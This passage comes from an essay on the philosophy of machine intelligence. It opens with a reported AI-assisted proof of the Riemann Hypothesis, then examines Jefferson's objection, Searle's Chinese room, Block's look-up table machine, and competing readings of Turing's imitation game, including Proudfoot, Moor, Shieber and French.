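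Alpöge's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, describes how he and Claude divided the work. Alpöge planned to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the right comparable situation for the real problem. After that, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier proof of a simpler version of the hypothesis had counted how many times a function vanishes at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude imitated the effect with a chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, which is a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians.

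The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about AI, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that current AI could not have found the proof alone, and that it took months of extensive guidance from Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician. Quanta Magazine also says that this result, unlike other recent ones, needed its human guide's expertise. On this evidence, Marcus is probably right about the collaboration. In Turing's comparison, Alpöge kept adding neutrons to the pile, whereas in October a single prompt was usually enough. But Alpöge's guidance does not account for the steps that left him in awe, so it does not show that Claude originated nothing.

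Mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions came to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. Computers have checked a very long chain of consequences that no person has yet followed from end to end. This is an extreme case of Turing's point that knowing the facts does not mean knowing their consequences.

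Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which holds that credit and responsibility for a proof belong to humans. David Holmes, who helped write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship has always combined several roles: having the idea, writing the text, taking responsibility for it and being able to answer questions about it. He said that a language model cannot fill all of them. Lovelace's objection concerns only the first role, and people's most consistent contribution to that role in 2026 was choosing the questions.

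## The objection that behaviour does not show understanding

In *The mind of mechanical man* (1949), a London lecture, Geoffrey Jefferson said he would accept that "machine equals brain" only if a machine could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He said that no mechanism could feel pleasure at its successes, or grief when its valves fuse (valves were the glass tubes that early computers used as switches). An engineer could make a machine signal such feelings artificially, but Jefferson dismissed this as "an easy contrivance".

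Turing first answered the objection in *The Times*, partly as a joke. According to Gonçalves, Turing did not think even sonnets could be ruled out for machines, though he found the comparison a little unfair because another machine would better appreciate a machine's sonnet. He replied more fully in the *Mind* paper, under the heading "The Argument from Consciousness".

### The polite convention and the oral examination

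Turing took Jefferson to be denying that the imitation game was a valid test. In its most extreme form, he wrote, this view implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine and feel oneself thinking. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, the view that we can be sure only of our own mind. Turing granted that it might be the most logical view, but said it makes communicating ideas difficult, since A will believe that only A thinks and B will believe that only B does. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, he wrote, people usually adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks".

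Turing was sure that Jefferson was not a solipsist, and expected him to accept the game as a test once Jefferson saw how familiar it was. The oral examination, or *viva voce*, is a version of the game without player B, and examiners already use it to find out whether a candidate understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

Turing imagined examining a machine whose sonnet begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to one. The examiner then asks whether Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of Dickens's first novel, reminds it of Christmas. The machine agrees that he does, in a way, and the examiner observes that Christmas is a winter's day. The machine replies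 that the examiner can't be serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one.

Turing did not know whether Jefferson would still say the machine was only signalling, but he doubted that Jefferson would call such answers "an easy contrivance" if the machine could keep them up. He thought Jefferson meant that phrase to cover simpler devices, such as a recording of someone reading a sonnet, switched on from time to time.

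The Manchester philosopher Wolfe Mays agreed with Jefferson. In *Can Machines Think?* (1952), he argued that if a machine said "I feel toothache", we would not take the statement as we take it from a person, because it expresses a private experience that we refuse to attribute to machines. He wrote that we might suppose there was a gramophone record inside. That is a reasonable explanation for the toothache sentence, which a record could produce, but no ordinary record could have answered the question about Christmas.

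### Whether Turing changed the subject

Jefferson's demand was about what causes a sonnet, and Turing replied by asking how anyone could know the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds that Jefferson's passage mixes several ideas. One is that we could be certain that a machine thinks only by being the machine, which Turing's remarks about solipsism answer effectively. But the passage also suggests that a mind must be conscious of itself, and that no intellect can exist without desires and emotions.

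Jefferson could also have avoided solipsism by arguing that other people have brains and nerves like his own, which gives him a reason to credit them with feelings, and that he has no such reason with valves and wires. The polite convention covers people, so Turing needed a reason to extend it to machines, and he meant the oral examination to provide one.

The examination is good evidence of understanding, because someone who can explain what a change of wording would spoil, and can answer an unexpected objection, has shown much of what we ordinarily mean by understanding a line of verse. It is much weaker evidence of feeling. Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, points out that a perfect actor could pretend to be in pain without being in pain. In the same way, a machine might give moving answers about grief without feeling any. Block says it is hard to see how anyone could pretend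 perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent, though he went on to describe a machine that he thought could do it.

Turing answered Jefferson about thought but not about emotion, and he more or less admitted this. He wrote that he did not want to give the impression that there was no mystery about consciousness, and that trying to locate it leads to something of a paradox. But he did not think anyone had to solve these mysteries before answering the question in his paper. This does change the subject, but Turing did it openly and was entitled to, since he claimed only that computers could behave intelligently, not that they would have feelings. To defeat that claim, Jefferson would have had to show that intelligence requires feeling, but he only asserts this in the passage Turing quoted.

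Two other objections in the *Mind* paper do not depend on evidence. The theological objection is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to humans but not to animals or machines. Turing replied that this restricts God's power, since God could give an elephant a soul if he saw fit, probably along with a better brain. People who built thinking machines would, like parents, be providing "mansions for the souls" that God creates. He called this mere speculation, and recalled that people had once quoted the Bible against Copernicus. The "heads in the sand" objection is that thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they are impossible. Turing thought that people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation, and suggested that they might find it in the transmigration of souls. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that such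 fears might be a reason not to build thinking machines but give no reason to think that building them is impossible.

### Searle's room

The American philosopher John Searle developed an argument against machine understanding that does not depend on emotions. When he published *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), researchers at Yale had written programmes that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. A programme could answer that the man had not eaten the hamburger, although the story does not say so. Some people claimed that the programme understood the story, and Searle set out to show that it did not.

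Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese, so the characters are "meaningless squiggles" to him. People outside pass him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first, and then a third, with rules for which symbols to hand back. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. He does not know that the people outside call the second batch a story, the third batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. In time he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

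The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English ones. To answer the Chinese questions, he does everything a computer does when it runs the programme, and he still does not know that the story is about a hamburger.

Searle later set out the argument in steps:

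1. A computer programme is purely formal. It specifies what to do with symbols on the basis of their shapes, whatever they mean.
2. Minds have contents. A person who understands a sentence knows what it is about.
3. Handling symbols according to their shapes is not enough, by itself, to give them a meaning.
4. Therefore running a programme is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

Most of the dispute concerns the third step, which Searle supports with the example of the room.

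### The system and the robot

Defenders of machine understanding replied to Searle that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols. They argued that the whole system understands Chinese even though the man does not, just as a person can understand English even though no single nerve cell does.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese. Searle also found it implausible that the man and some bits of paper could together understand Chinese if the man alone did not.

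This reply assumes that if a man does not understand something, no part of him does. Copeland objects that this is unsafe to assume, because part of a person's brain may solve difficult equations whenever he catches a ball, even though he would sincerely say he cannot solve them. If the man who has memorised the rules were asked in Chinese whether he understands Chinese, he would answer "yes". Searle thinks this answer shows no understanding, but he cannot prove it by asking the man in English, because defenders of the systems reply never claimed that the English speaker would understand Chinese.

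Other critics suggested putting the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. Its symbols would then be connected to real things, such as hamburgers, unlike the symbols in the room. Searle answered that these critics were already conceding that handling symbols is not enough. He also thought the robot would make no difference. If he were inside it, some of the symbols he received would come from the camera and some of those he handed back would move the arms, but he would not know this and would still just be following rules.

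His second point has the same weakness as his answer about memorising the rules, since it shows what the man would not know, but the question was about the robot. The first point is stronger. Someone who thinks understanding requires contact with the world has given up the view that the right programme is enough. Turing had not taken a side, since he was willing to try both teaching a machine abstract activities such as chess and giving one the best sense organs that money could buy.

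Our intuition about the room is also less reliable than it seems, because it depends on picturing a small task. A language model with a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, needs about two trillion multiplications and additions to produce one token if it uses every parameter. A man doing one of these operations every second would take about 63,000 years. He would not understand the resulting word, but nobody has much experience of processes on this scale, so it is hard to know what else would be happening.

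Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* argues that large language models fatally undermine Searle's argument. They do not affect its logic, because the man in the room could in principle do a model's arithmetic by hand, but they do make Searle's picture of a programme look out of date. The rules in the room match one squiggle with another, whereas a language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, which training adjusts so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. Searle would call these lists more squiggles, but his opponents can answer that such relations between words are a large part of meaning.

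### What the room leaves untouched

Searle's argument assumes that the programme succeeds, so it cannot count against Turing's claim that a computer could play the imitation game well. Searle attacked only the inference from such behaviour to understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains his distinction between "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right programme literally understands, and "weak AI", the view that computers only simulate thought but are useful for studying it. Searle had no objection to weak AI.

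Searle accepted that a machine could think, since he regarded the brain as one, and he allowed that people might build another machine with the same causal powers. He argued that a machine would not think merely because it ran a certain programme. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes his wider target as functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its causal role and not by the material that plays the role.

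Searle also considered a reply very close to Turing's polite convention, that if behaviour is our only evidence that other people understand Chinese, we should accept the same evidence from a computer. He answered that the question is what I attribute to other people when I say that they have minds, not how I know that they have them. This distinction is fair, and it also applies to Turing's reply to Jefferson. But if perfect conversation is possible without understanding, we need other evidence to decide who or what understands, and Searle's evidence was that other people have brains like his. That would be little help in judging a creature from another planet, or a machine that differed from both brains and present computers.

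### Every answer in advance

Turing had dismissed the recording of a sonnet because it could not answer questions. But Claude Shannon and John McCarthy wrote in 1956, in a preface that Copeland quotes, that a machine could in principle store a complete set of arbitrarily chosen responses to all possible inputs. It would look up each response in a "dictionary", taking account of what had happened so far. They thought this machine would satisfy what they called Turing's definition of thinking but would not match our usual idea of it. They wanted a definition to take account of how a machine arrives at its responses, so that it would distinguish a person who thinks out a problem from one who has memorised the answer.

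The Polish writer Stanisław Lem had a similar idea. As Łupkowski (2024) describes in *Straw Man Fallacy of the Complete Conversation System Claim*, Lem imagined a gramophone the size of a planet, holding a hundred trillion recorded answers. He realised that the designer would have to record whole conversations, not just separate answers.

In 1981 Block worked out the idea in detail. He considered all the strings of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. There are enormously many of them but their number is finite. A very large team of programmers goes through the possible conversations and keeps those in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make them convincing, the programmers might imagine how Block's Aunt Bertha would reply. The machine then works as follows:

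1. The interrogator types a sentence, A.
2. The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with A, chooses one at random and types its second sentence, B.
3. The interrogator types another sentence, C.
4. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, chooses one and types its fourth sentence. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

The look-up table machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". Any clever pun it made would be one that a programmer had thought of. He compared the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's play looks brilliant but is no evidence that he is good at chess.

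Block claimed that at least one way of producing sensible behaviour, looking up every response, is not intelligent. This differs from Lovelace's objection, because he agreed that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence even though people had built it, just as children's intelligence is their own although their parents produced it. He also did not require machines to think as people do. He imagined Martians who behave like us but process information very differently, and said it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

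The machine would also have to time its answers correctly. McDermott (2013) points out in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* that Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. If the machine answered both equally fast, the interrogator might notice, so the table must store the pauses along with the words.

### The size of the table

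Suppose a conversation is only 1,000 characters long, about 200 words, and uses an alphabet of 30 characters, including spaces and punctuation. The number of possible strings is then 30 to the power 1,000, or about 10^1477. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, so even if every atom could store one string, a table listing every string would need about 10^1397 universes.

Most of these strings are gibberish, so a table of only sensible conversations would be smaller. English is so predictable that, by one estimate, each character adds only about one bit of information, far less than an alphabet of 30 allows. That would leave 2^1,000 strings, or about 10^301, which is still 10^221 times the number of atoms. For an hour's conversation, Block assumed 100 sentences, each with 10^15 sensible possibilities, and arrived at 10^1500 strings.

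Block did not think the machine's size mattered. He was attacking the idea that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly, and if that is a claim about the concept of intelligence, a single imaginable exception refutes it. He also suggested ways to make the machine smaller. Its programmers could store the conversations as a branching tree, so that conversations with the same beginning share it. They could limit the vocabulary to the 850 words of Basic English, or combine a smaller tree with the sort of tricks ELIZA used. But he conceded that such measures only postpone the explosion in size, because the point of the machine is "to substitute memory for intelligence".

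### Whether an impossible machine matters

Turing's principle is that whatever plays the imitation game satisfactorily thinks. Copeland answers that Turing never needed this to hold in every imaginable world. Block's machine shows that the principle is false in a world where someone could store and search a table of astronomical size. That would refute Turing if he had defined thinking as success in the game, because a definition must hold in every possible world. But a test only has to work on the machines it might actually be used on. A doctor can rely on a blood test even if it could give the wrong result for a being with different chemistry.

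Copeland finds a hint of this reply in the 1952 radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*. Max Newman said that he could write a routine in an hour or two to make the Manchester computer analyse every possible variation in chess and find the best move, if nobody minded it taking thousands of millions of years. He said that solving a problem meant finding a way to do it in a reasonable time. Turing answered that all the real technical difficulty would lie in this "time factor".

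Proudfoot reports Copeland's view that these remarks suggest a reply to Block about both storage and speed. That reads a good deal into them, since Turing and Newman were discussing calculation, not stored conversations. A well-organised table might even be fast, because the machine would only have to follow one branch of the tree. Turing's guess that a machine could play well with a billion binary digits of storage is better evidence that he did not have a look-up table in mind. Even if each conversation took up just one digit, a table of that size could only cover conversations of about 30 bits, or six words at five bits a word.

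The computer scientist Stuart Shieber quantified this practical doubt in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), calculating how long such a machine could keep up a conversation under the laws of physics. He assumed that people speak 200 words a minute and that each word carries five bits of information, so each second of conversation multiplies the size of the table by about 100,000. Shieber allowed the machine a memory as big as the universe, with one bit in every cube about 10^-35 metres across, which he called a gross overestimate. Even then, the machine would run out of answers after about 37 seconds. If the universe were ten times older, and so ten times wider, the machine would last only about 0.6 seconds longer.

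| Memory | Longest test |
|---|---|
| The size of the universe, ignoring the time signals take | 37 seconds |
| Close enough for signals to arrive before the test ends | 27 seconds |
| One mile in radius, at the same density | 23 seconds |
| One mile in radius, with a trillion bits per cubic centimetre | 6 seconds |

Shieber concluded that the limit is too short for a proper Turing test. A test of five minutes, the length in Turing's own forecast, would need a table of about 10^1505 entries on the same assumptions. Block could reply that he had considered worlds with different physics, where matter is infinitely divisible and a table of any size might fit inside a head. That reply protects his argument against defining intelligence by behaviour, but it does not show that a real machine that passed a real test might be a look-up table.

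Shieber's calculation also does not rule out a machine that mixes stored answers with tricks, because his limit applies only to a complete table. Block thought such a machine might do as well as most people, who get bored and misread questions. Whether it would fool a suspicious interrogator depends on how long the test lasts and what the interrogator asks.

McDermott does not see what difference possible worlds make, and attacks Block's judgement of the machine instead. If scientists had a programme that reproduced a human mind, an automatic procedure could in principle convert it into a table by working out every reply in advance, without anyone having to think up the replies. McDermott argues that we should grant this "optimized" version whatever mental states we would grant the original, since it would have the same intelligence and only a shorter life. He is right that looking up an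 answer does not prove stupidity, since we would need to know how the table was made. But a schoolboy who has written down the answers to every possible examination question no longer has to work them out. Similarly, if the thinking took place while the procedure was filling the table, the machine may not be thinking when it searches the table afterwards.

Łupkowski treats Block's look-up table and Searle's Chinese room as the same type of argument, and thinks both attack a straw man. He also argues that no procedure could answer every question in a game of unlimited length, but he admits that every machine would fail such a game, whether it thinks or not. Block's machine also only has to last an hour. Unlike Block's table, Searle's rule book can contain any programme, including a compact one that works out its replies, so calculations about storage do not affect Searle's argument. Searle's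 reason for rejecting the inference from behaviour to understanding would apply to every digital computer, while Block's applies only to machines that have their answers ready.

### Memorisation in language models

If Copeland and Shieber are right, Block's machine does not undermine the Turing test as a practical test. But Block's main point still stands, that intelligence depends partly on how a machine produces its behaviour. Shieber's defence similarly assumes that it matters how a machine produces its replies. In an earlier article, he argued that a test can show whether a machine meets the extra conditions that critics demand. A long conversation is evidence of intelligence partly because no machine could have stored all the answers, so one that keeps replying sensibly must be working at least some of them out.

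A large language model cannot be a complete look-up table. A model with a trillion 16-bit parameters can store 16 trillion bits, which on Shieber's assumptions would cover less than three seconds of conversation. It could not hold all of its training text either, since ten trillion words at five bits each would take 50 trillion bits, about three times its capacity. It therefore has to rely on regularities that apply to many different texts.

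A language model can still memorise a great deal. Researchers have made models repeat long passages of their training text word for word, and models memorise best the text that appears many times in their training. A good answer to a well-known question may therefore be closer to Block's table than to reasoning, even if the same model works out its answers to other questions. The distinction that Shannon and McCarthy drew in 1956 is now a practical problem for anyone who tests a model. When an exam and its solutions are on the internet, a high score may partly measure memory. The open mathematical problems that OpenAI's model solved in October 2026 are better evidence of reasoning, because nobody had written down the solutions, although the model may have memorised many of the methods.

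A language model might now answer the questions in Turing's own sample oral examination from memory. Books and websites have reprinted his exchange about the summer's day and Mr Pickwick for decades, so a model's training data very probably includes it, along with many essays on Shakespeare's sonnet. A better test of whether a model understands poetry would be to change a word in a newly written poem and ask how the change made it worse.

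## Whether Turing defined intelligence or gave evidence for it

Many readers have taken Turing to be defining intelligence. If he was, a machine that passes his test is intelligent by definition, and nobody could later discover that it was not. If passing is only evidence, someone who examined the machine more closely might find good reason to doubt that it is intelligent.

### The test as a definition

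Wolfe Mays referred in 1952 to Turing's "behaviourist criterion". Behaviourist psychologists studied what people and animals do rather than their private experience. Some philosophers went further, holding that having a mind just means behaving, or being ready to behave, in certain ways. Gilbert Ryle, who edited *Mind* when it published Turing's paper, had argued in 1949 that calling people intelligent describes how they act, not a hidden process behind their actions. Readers of the journal could easily assume that Turing held a similar view.

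Shannon and McCarthy also treated the test as a definition in their 1956 preface, and saw it as an advantage that the definition was "operational". The term comes from physics, where Percy Bridgman had argued in 1927 that a concept means no more than the operations people use to measure it. Length, for example, is whatever one gets by laying a measuring rod end to end. An operational definition of thinking would likewise make the word mean no more than passing the test.

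Copeland quotes three later writers who repeated the description. In 1990, Block referred to Turing's influential "behaviorist definition of intelligence". Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, said that Turing had introduced an operational definition "by means of a sexual guessing game". In *The Turing Test: The First 50 Years* (2000), the psychologist Robert French called the test a simple operational definition and gave it much of the credit for starting the field of AI.

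Defining intelligence by behaviour suited people who wanted to build something, because they could start work without first settling what a mind is. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth summer project described the problem of artificial intelligence as getting a machine to do things that people would call intelligent if a human did them. Like Turing's test, this standard is based on behaviour, but it does not require the machine to imitate a person. A machine that instantly multiplied two ten-digit numbers would meet the standard, since people would call a person who did that intelligent, but in Turing's game the same speed would reveal that it was a machine.

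Hayes and Ford (1995), in *Turing Test Considered Harmful*, agreed that the test had helped start AI, but argued that it had become a burden to the field and belonged in the history books. They and French probably overstate its early influence on practical work. The Logic Theorist proved theorems and the Advice Taker was supposed to plan a trip to the airport, but neither had to pass for a person. Researchers could admire Turing's test as a statement of their ambition without trying to build a program that could pass it.

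### What Turing wrote about definitions

Copeland finds no textual evidence that Turing was offering a definition. In the *Mind* paper, Turing called the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", but he began the paper by declining to define the word. He hardly used the word "intelligence". The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, counts one occurrence after the title, in a passage about designing the machine.

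The word "criterion" proves little by itself. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, whose Cambridge lectures Turing attended in 1939, had distinguished criteria, which are part of a definition, from symptoms. If doctors define a disease as the presence of a certain bacillus, then finding the bacillus is the criterion of the disease, while an inflamed throat is only a symptom. Turing could have meant "criterion" in this sense, but nothing shows that he did.

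Turing's remarks in the 1952 radio discussion are much better evidence that he was not defining thinking. He said that he did not want to define it, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". Someone who thought that "thinking" meant passing a test would not have said this, even as a joke, because no interrogator can hear the buzzing. Turing added that people did not need to agree on a definition, but did need to separate the properties of a brain they wanted to discuss from those they did not, such as its having the consistency of cold porridge.

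A passage in the *Mind* paper shows that Turing offered the game as evidence of intelligence, not a definition of it. He considered the objection that the game is unfair to the machine. A man pretending to be a machine would do very badly, because his slow and inaccurate arithmetic would give him away at once. Turing asked whether machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. He called this objection very strong, and replied only that it need not trouble us if a machine can be built that plays the game well.

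Turing therefore accepted that a machine might think and still fail the test. A definition of thinking must give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and passing the test may be sufficient but is not necessary. Copeland compares passing to breathing spontaneously, which shows that a person is alive, although a patient on a ventilator may be alive too.

This refutes the claim that Turing defined thinking as success in the game, but not everything that people have meant by calling him a behaviourist. He might still have believed that passing guarantees thought simply because of what "thinking" means. French seems to have meant this weaker view, since he summed up the "operational definition" as the principle that whatever acts sufficiently intelligent is intelligent. That principle does not imply that whatever fails is unintelligent. To rule out the weaker view, we need to explain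 why passing should be any reason to believe that a machine thinks.

Turing also could not avoid giving such an account by saying that he had replaced one question with another. The philosopher James Moor made this point in 1976, in a passage quoted in Shieber's *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007). Moor asked how we can judge whether the new question is a proper replacement if the original is too meaningless to discuss. Nobody would care that a computer had learnt to play another game unless the game had something to do with what we ordinarily call thinking. Shieber gives the example of a proposal to replace "Can machines think?" with a test of whether they can calculate square roots to any number of places.

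### Intelligence as an "emotional concept"

Proudfoot finds the missing connection in "Intelligence as an emotional concept", the last section of Turing's 1948 report. There Turing says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends partly on our own state of mind. He adds that if we can explain and predict its behaviour, or if it seems to have little underlying plan, "we have little temptation to imagine intelligence". He then describes the chess version of the imitation game as an experiment "on these lines".

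Proudfoot concludes that Turing took intelligence to be a response-dependent concept. Philosophers often say this about colour: an object is red if and only if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. The observers' response is then part of what makes the object red, and not just a clue to its redness. She adapts the pattern to Turing as follows:

1. A machine is intelligent if and only if it appears intelligent to normal people in normal conditions.
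2. Since Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail his test, the words "and only if" have to go.
3. The normal people are average interrogators, who are not experts on machines. The normal conditions are an imitation game in which they may raise almost any subject.
4. The principle has to hold only in the actual world, so an imaginary look-up table machine is no counterexample.

Under the resulting formula, a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, an average interrogator finds it intelligent in an unrestricted imitation game.

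This reading explains some things that a behaviourist reading does not. Turing's replacement question is how often the interrogator will decide wrongly. That is a strange way to measure a machine's abilities, since a behaviourist could have given the machine a set of problems, with no hidden rival and no deception. Proudfoot finds that Turing's remarks on originality also shift the question from the machine to the people watching it. In a 1951 broadcast, Turing said that if a machine did something interesting that its programmers had not anticipated, he would be inclined to say that it "had originated something".

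Peter Millican, an Oxford philosopher, reads the 1948 section as a warning against prejudice in our judgements of intelligence, and Gonçalves holds a similar view. Proudfoot answers that Turing used "emotional" in several ways. Turing called some objections to machine intelligence "purely emotional", meaning that argument could not affect them, but he also wrote that the idea of intelligence is "emotional rather than mathematical". The second remark is about the concept of intelligence and does not accuse anyone of bias.

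She is probably right about the word, but her conclusion goes further than the text. Turing wrote about what determines whether we *regard* something as intelligent, and one can accept his account while holding that the thing is or isn't intelligent regardless of how we regard it. His phrase "temptation to imagine" suggests that we may be wrong. He may also have had another reason for using human interrogators in the game, the same one a tea company has for employing tasters, who detect differences that its instruments miss but whose opinion doesn't make the tea good.

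### A gullible interrogator and a knowing one

A single gullible interrogator does not undermine the formula, because it refers to an average interrogator. The three-party test also gives some protection because, as Proudfoot argues, people who tend to see a mind in everything will see one in both players, so the tendency does not favour the machine.

Gullibility does not help an interrogator expose the machine, since someone who finds both players equally convincing has to guess. Suppose careful interrogators always detect a certain machine, but 60 per cent of interrogators are gullible and guess. The machine will win 30 per cent of its games, the figure in Turing's forecast, without having any of the abilities that a careful interrogator looks for. If everyone were gullible, it would win half its games.

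The average interrogator also changes over time. People who had never used a chatbot might have accepted a programme that their grandchildren would quickly see through. On Proudfoot's formula, the programme would have been intelligent when the grandparents questioned it, and the grandchildren could not say that their grandparents had been mistaken. If Proudfoot required ideal interrogators instead, they would presumably be people who are good at telling whether a machine is intelligent, and the formula would no longer explain what intelligence is.

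A different difficulty arises if the interrogator knows the machine's rules. Turing wrote in 1948 that one man might consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second "would have found out the rules of its behaviour". Under Proudfoot's formula, the first man's judgment is the one that counts, since average interrogators are not experts. Turing also excluded experts from his jury in 1952.

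Intelligence differs from colour in that a physicist who knows which wavelengths a tomato reflects still sees it as red, whereas Turing's second man stops seeing a machine as intelligent once he learns how it works. It seems arbitrary to let the less informed man decide whether the machine is intelligent. A stagehand who has seen the trapdoor knows more about a conjuring trick than the audience does, and the trick would not be magic even if an audience of average people believed it was.

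The second man could be wrong as well. If neuroscientists discovered the rules a person's brain follows, that person would not stop being intelligent. People who say that a machine's method is "really rather base" may be reacting only to the loss of mystery. What the man has learnt about the machine matters more than how he feels about it. Learning that it looks up every answer counts against its intelligence, but learning that it follows exact laws does not. This suggests that the interrogators' reactions are evidence about the machine that other evidence can overturn. Proudfoot's reading fits Turing's odd choice of game better than behaviourism does, but it gives people's impressions too much weight.

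Shlomo Danziger thinks that, for Turing, a machine counts as intelligent when society, rather than the interrogator, comes to see it that way, and that success in the game would help bring this about. Turing did predict such a change in how people speak. But he also thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, and Proudfoot rightly sees this as a serious problem for Danziger.

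### Passing as evidence

Moor proposed in 1976, and argued again in *The Status and Future of the Turing Test* (2001), that passing the test would be good inductive evidence of thinking, making the conclusion probable but not certain. We infer other people's thoughts in the same way, from what they say and do. Conversation is especially useful because the interrogator can test a suspicion. If they suspect that the machine is only rearranging the words of each question, for example, they can ask something that would confirm or refute this.

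If the game provides evidence of intelligence rather than defining it, gullible interrogators and those who know the machine's rules are less of a problem. A pass with gullible interrogators is weak evidence, so the experimenter should find better interrogators. If someone discovers the machine's rules, people should consider that further evidence alongside the result of the game.

Suppose, for illustration, that before the test we give a machine a 10 per cent chance of being intelligent, and that an intelligent machine would pass 80 per cent of the time. Our confidence after a pass then depends heavily on how often an unintelligent machine would also pass.

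| Chance that an unintelligent machine passes | Chance that a machine that has passed is intelligent |
|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 47 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 18 per cent |

A pass is therefore strong evidence of intelligence only if simple tricks rarely work. A five-minute conversation with a chatbot that changes the subject when it gets stuck may belong in the last row, while a long examination by a suspicious interrogator may belong in the first row.

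Shieber adds an idea from computer science called an interactive proof. One party convinces another by answering unpredictable questions, and a cheat has only a small chance of answering them all correctly. Suppose a woman claims that she can tell two brands of cola apart by taste. If she is guessing, she has a one in two chance of being right about the first glass, but a less than one in a million chance of being right about 20 glasses in a row. Twenty correct answers would not logically prove that she has the ability, but few people would still doubt it. Similarly, a machine that typed at random could produce a sensible conversation by luck, but longer and repeated tests make this too unlikely to matter.

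Shieber compares two attitudes to intelligence. Some philosophers treat it like a cold, which has a hidden cause, so a boy with all the symptoms may be faking to miss school. Others treat it like fluency in Italian, which consists in speaking the language well, so it would be silly to say that a man who has chatted in perfect Italian for an hour was faking. Shieber sides fully with neither. He grants Block's logical point about the look-up table machine, but thinks a test can rule out such a machine statistically. He does not claim to have ruled out every other way a machine could pass without being intelligent.

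Of the three accounts, Moor's best describes what the test can do. It also fits most of what Turing wrote, including his admission that a thinking machine might fail, his preference for repeated trials and his comparison with an oral examination. It fits his 1948 remarks about our state of mind less well. Turing may have held both views without separating them, since he never explained why success in the game should count as thinking.

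### The seagull test

Even if Turing's test gives evidence of intelligence, it may be evidence of only one kind. *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test* (French, 1990) makes this objection with a parable about two philosophers on a Nordic island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Trying to define flight, they reject moving through the air, because a thrown pebble does that, staying up, because clouds do that, and having wings and feathers, because penguins have them but don't fly. So they agree on a test in which they watch a seagull and an inventor's machine on two radar screens, carry out whatever experiments they like, and certify that the machine flies if they can never tell which is which.

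The seagull test correctly excludes pebbles and soap bubbles. But helicopters, jets and bats would fail it too, and perhaps even seagulls from elsewhere. French concluded that the Turing test similarly detects "culturally-oriented human intelligence" rather than intelligence in general.

He supported this with what he called subcognitive questions, which reveal the unconscious associations that people acquire by living in the world. Some involve rating invented names on a scale from 0 to 10. "Flugblogs" is a terrible name for a breakfast cereal because it brings to mind words such as "ugly", "blob" and "bog". "Flugly" sounds similar but would suit a child's teddy bear, though not a glamorous film star, because it also suggests "snugly" and "cuddly". Other questions use ordinary words. People asked to rate dry leaves as hiding places remember the piles they played in as children, which no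 dictionary mentions, and might answer 4.

In French's version of the test, the interrogator first puts 50 to 100 such questions to a group of people. She then asks both players the same questions and judges the one whose answers are closer to the group's average to be the human. French argued that a machine would always lose unless it had experienced the world as we have, because nobody could programme all those associations into it. He did not think forbidding such questions would help, since any sufficiently varied conversation depends on the same associations.

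French's forecast has done badly. Turney, a computer scientist in Canada, answered a sample of French's questions with a simple programme that sent queries to a search engine covering about 350 million web pages. The associations French thought a machine could acquire only by living are also present in what people write. Language models learn from far more text, and nobody has to programme the associations into them one by one. French's scoring method might favour a model, because a programme that has learnt from millions of writers could give answers closer to the average than any single person's.

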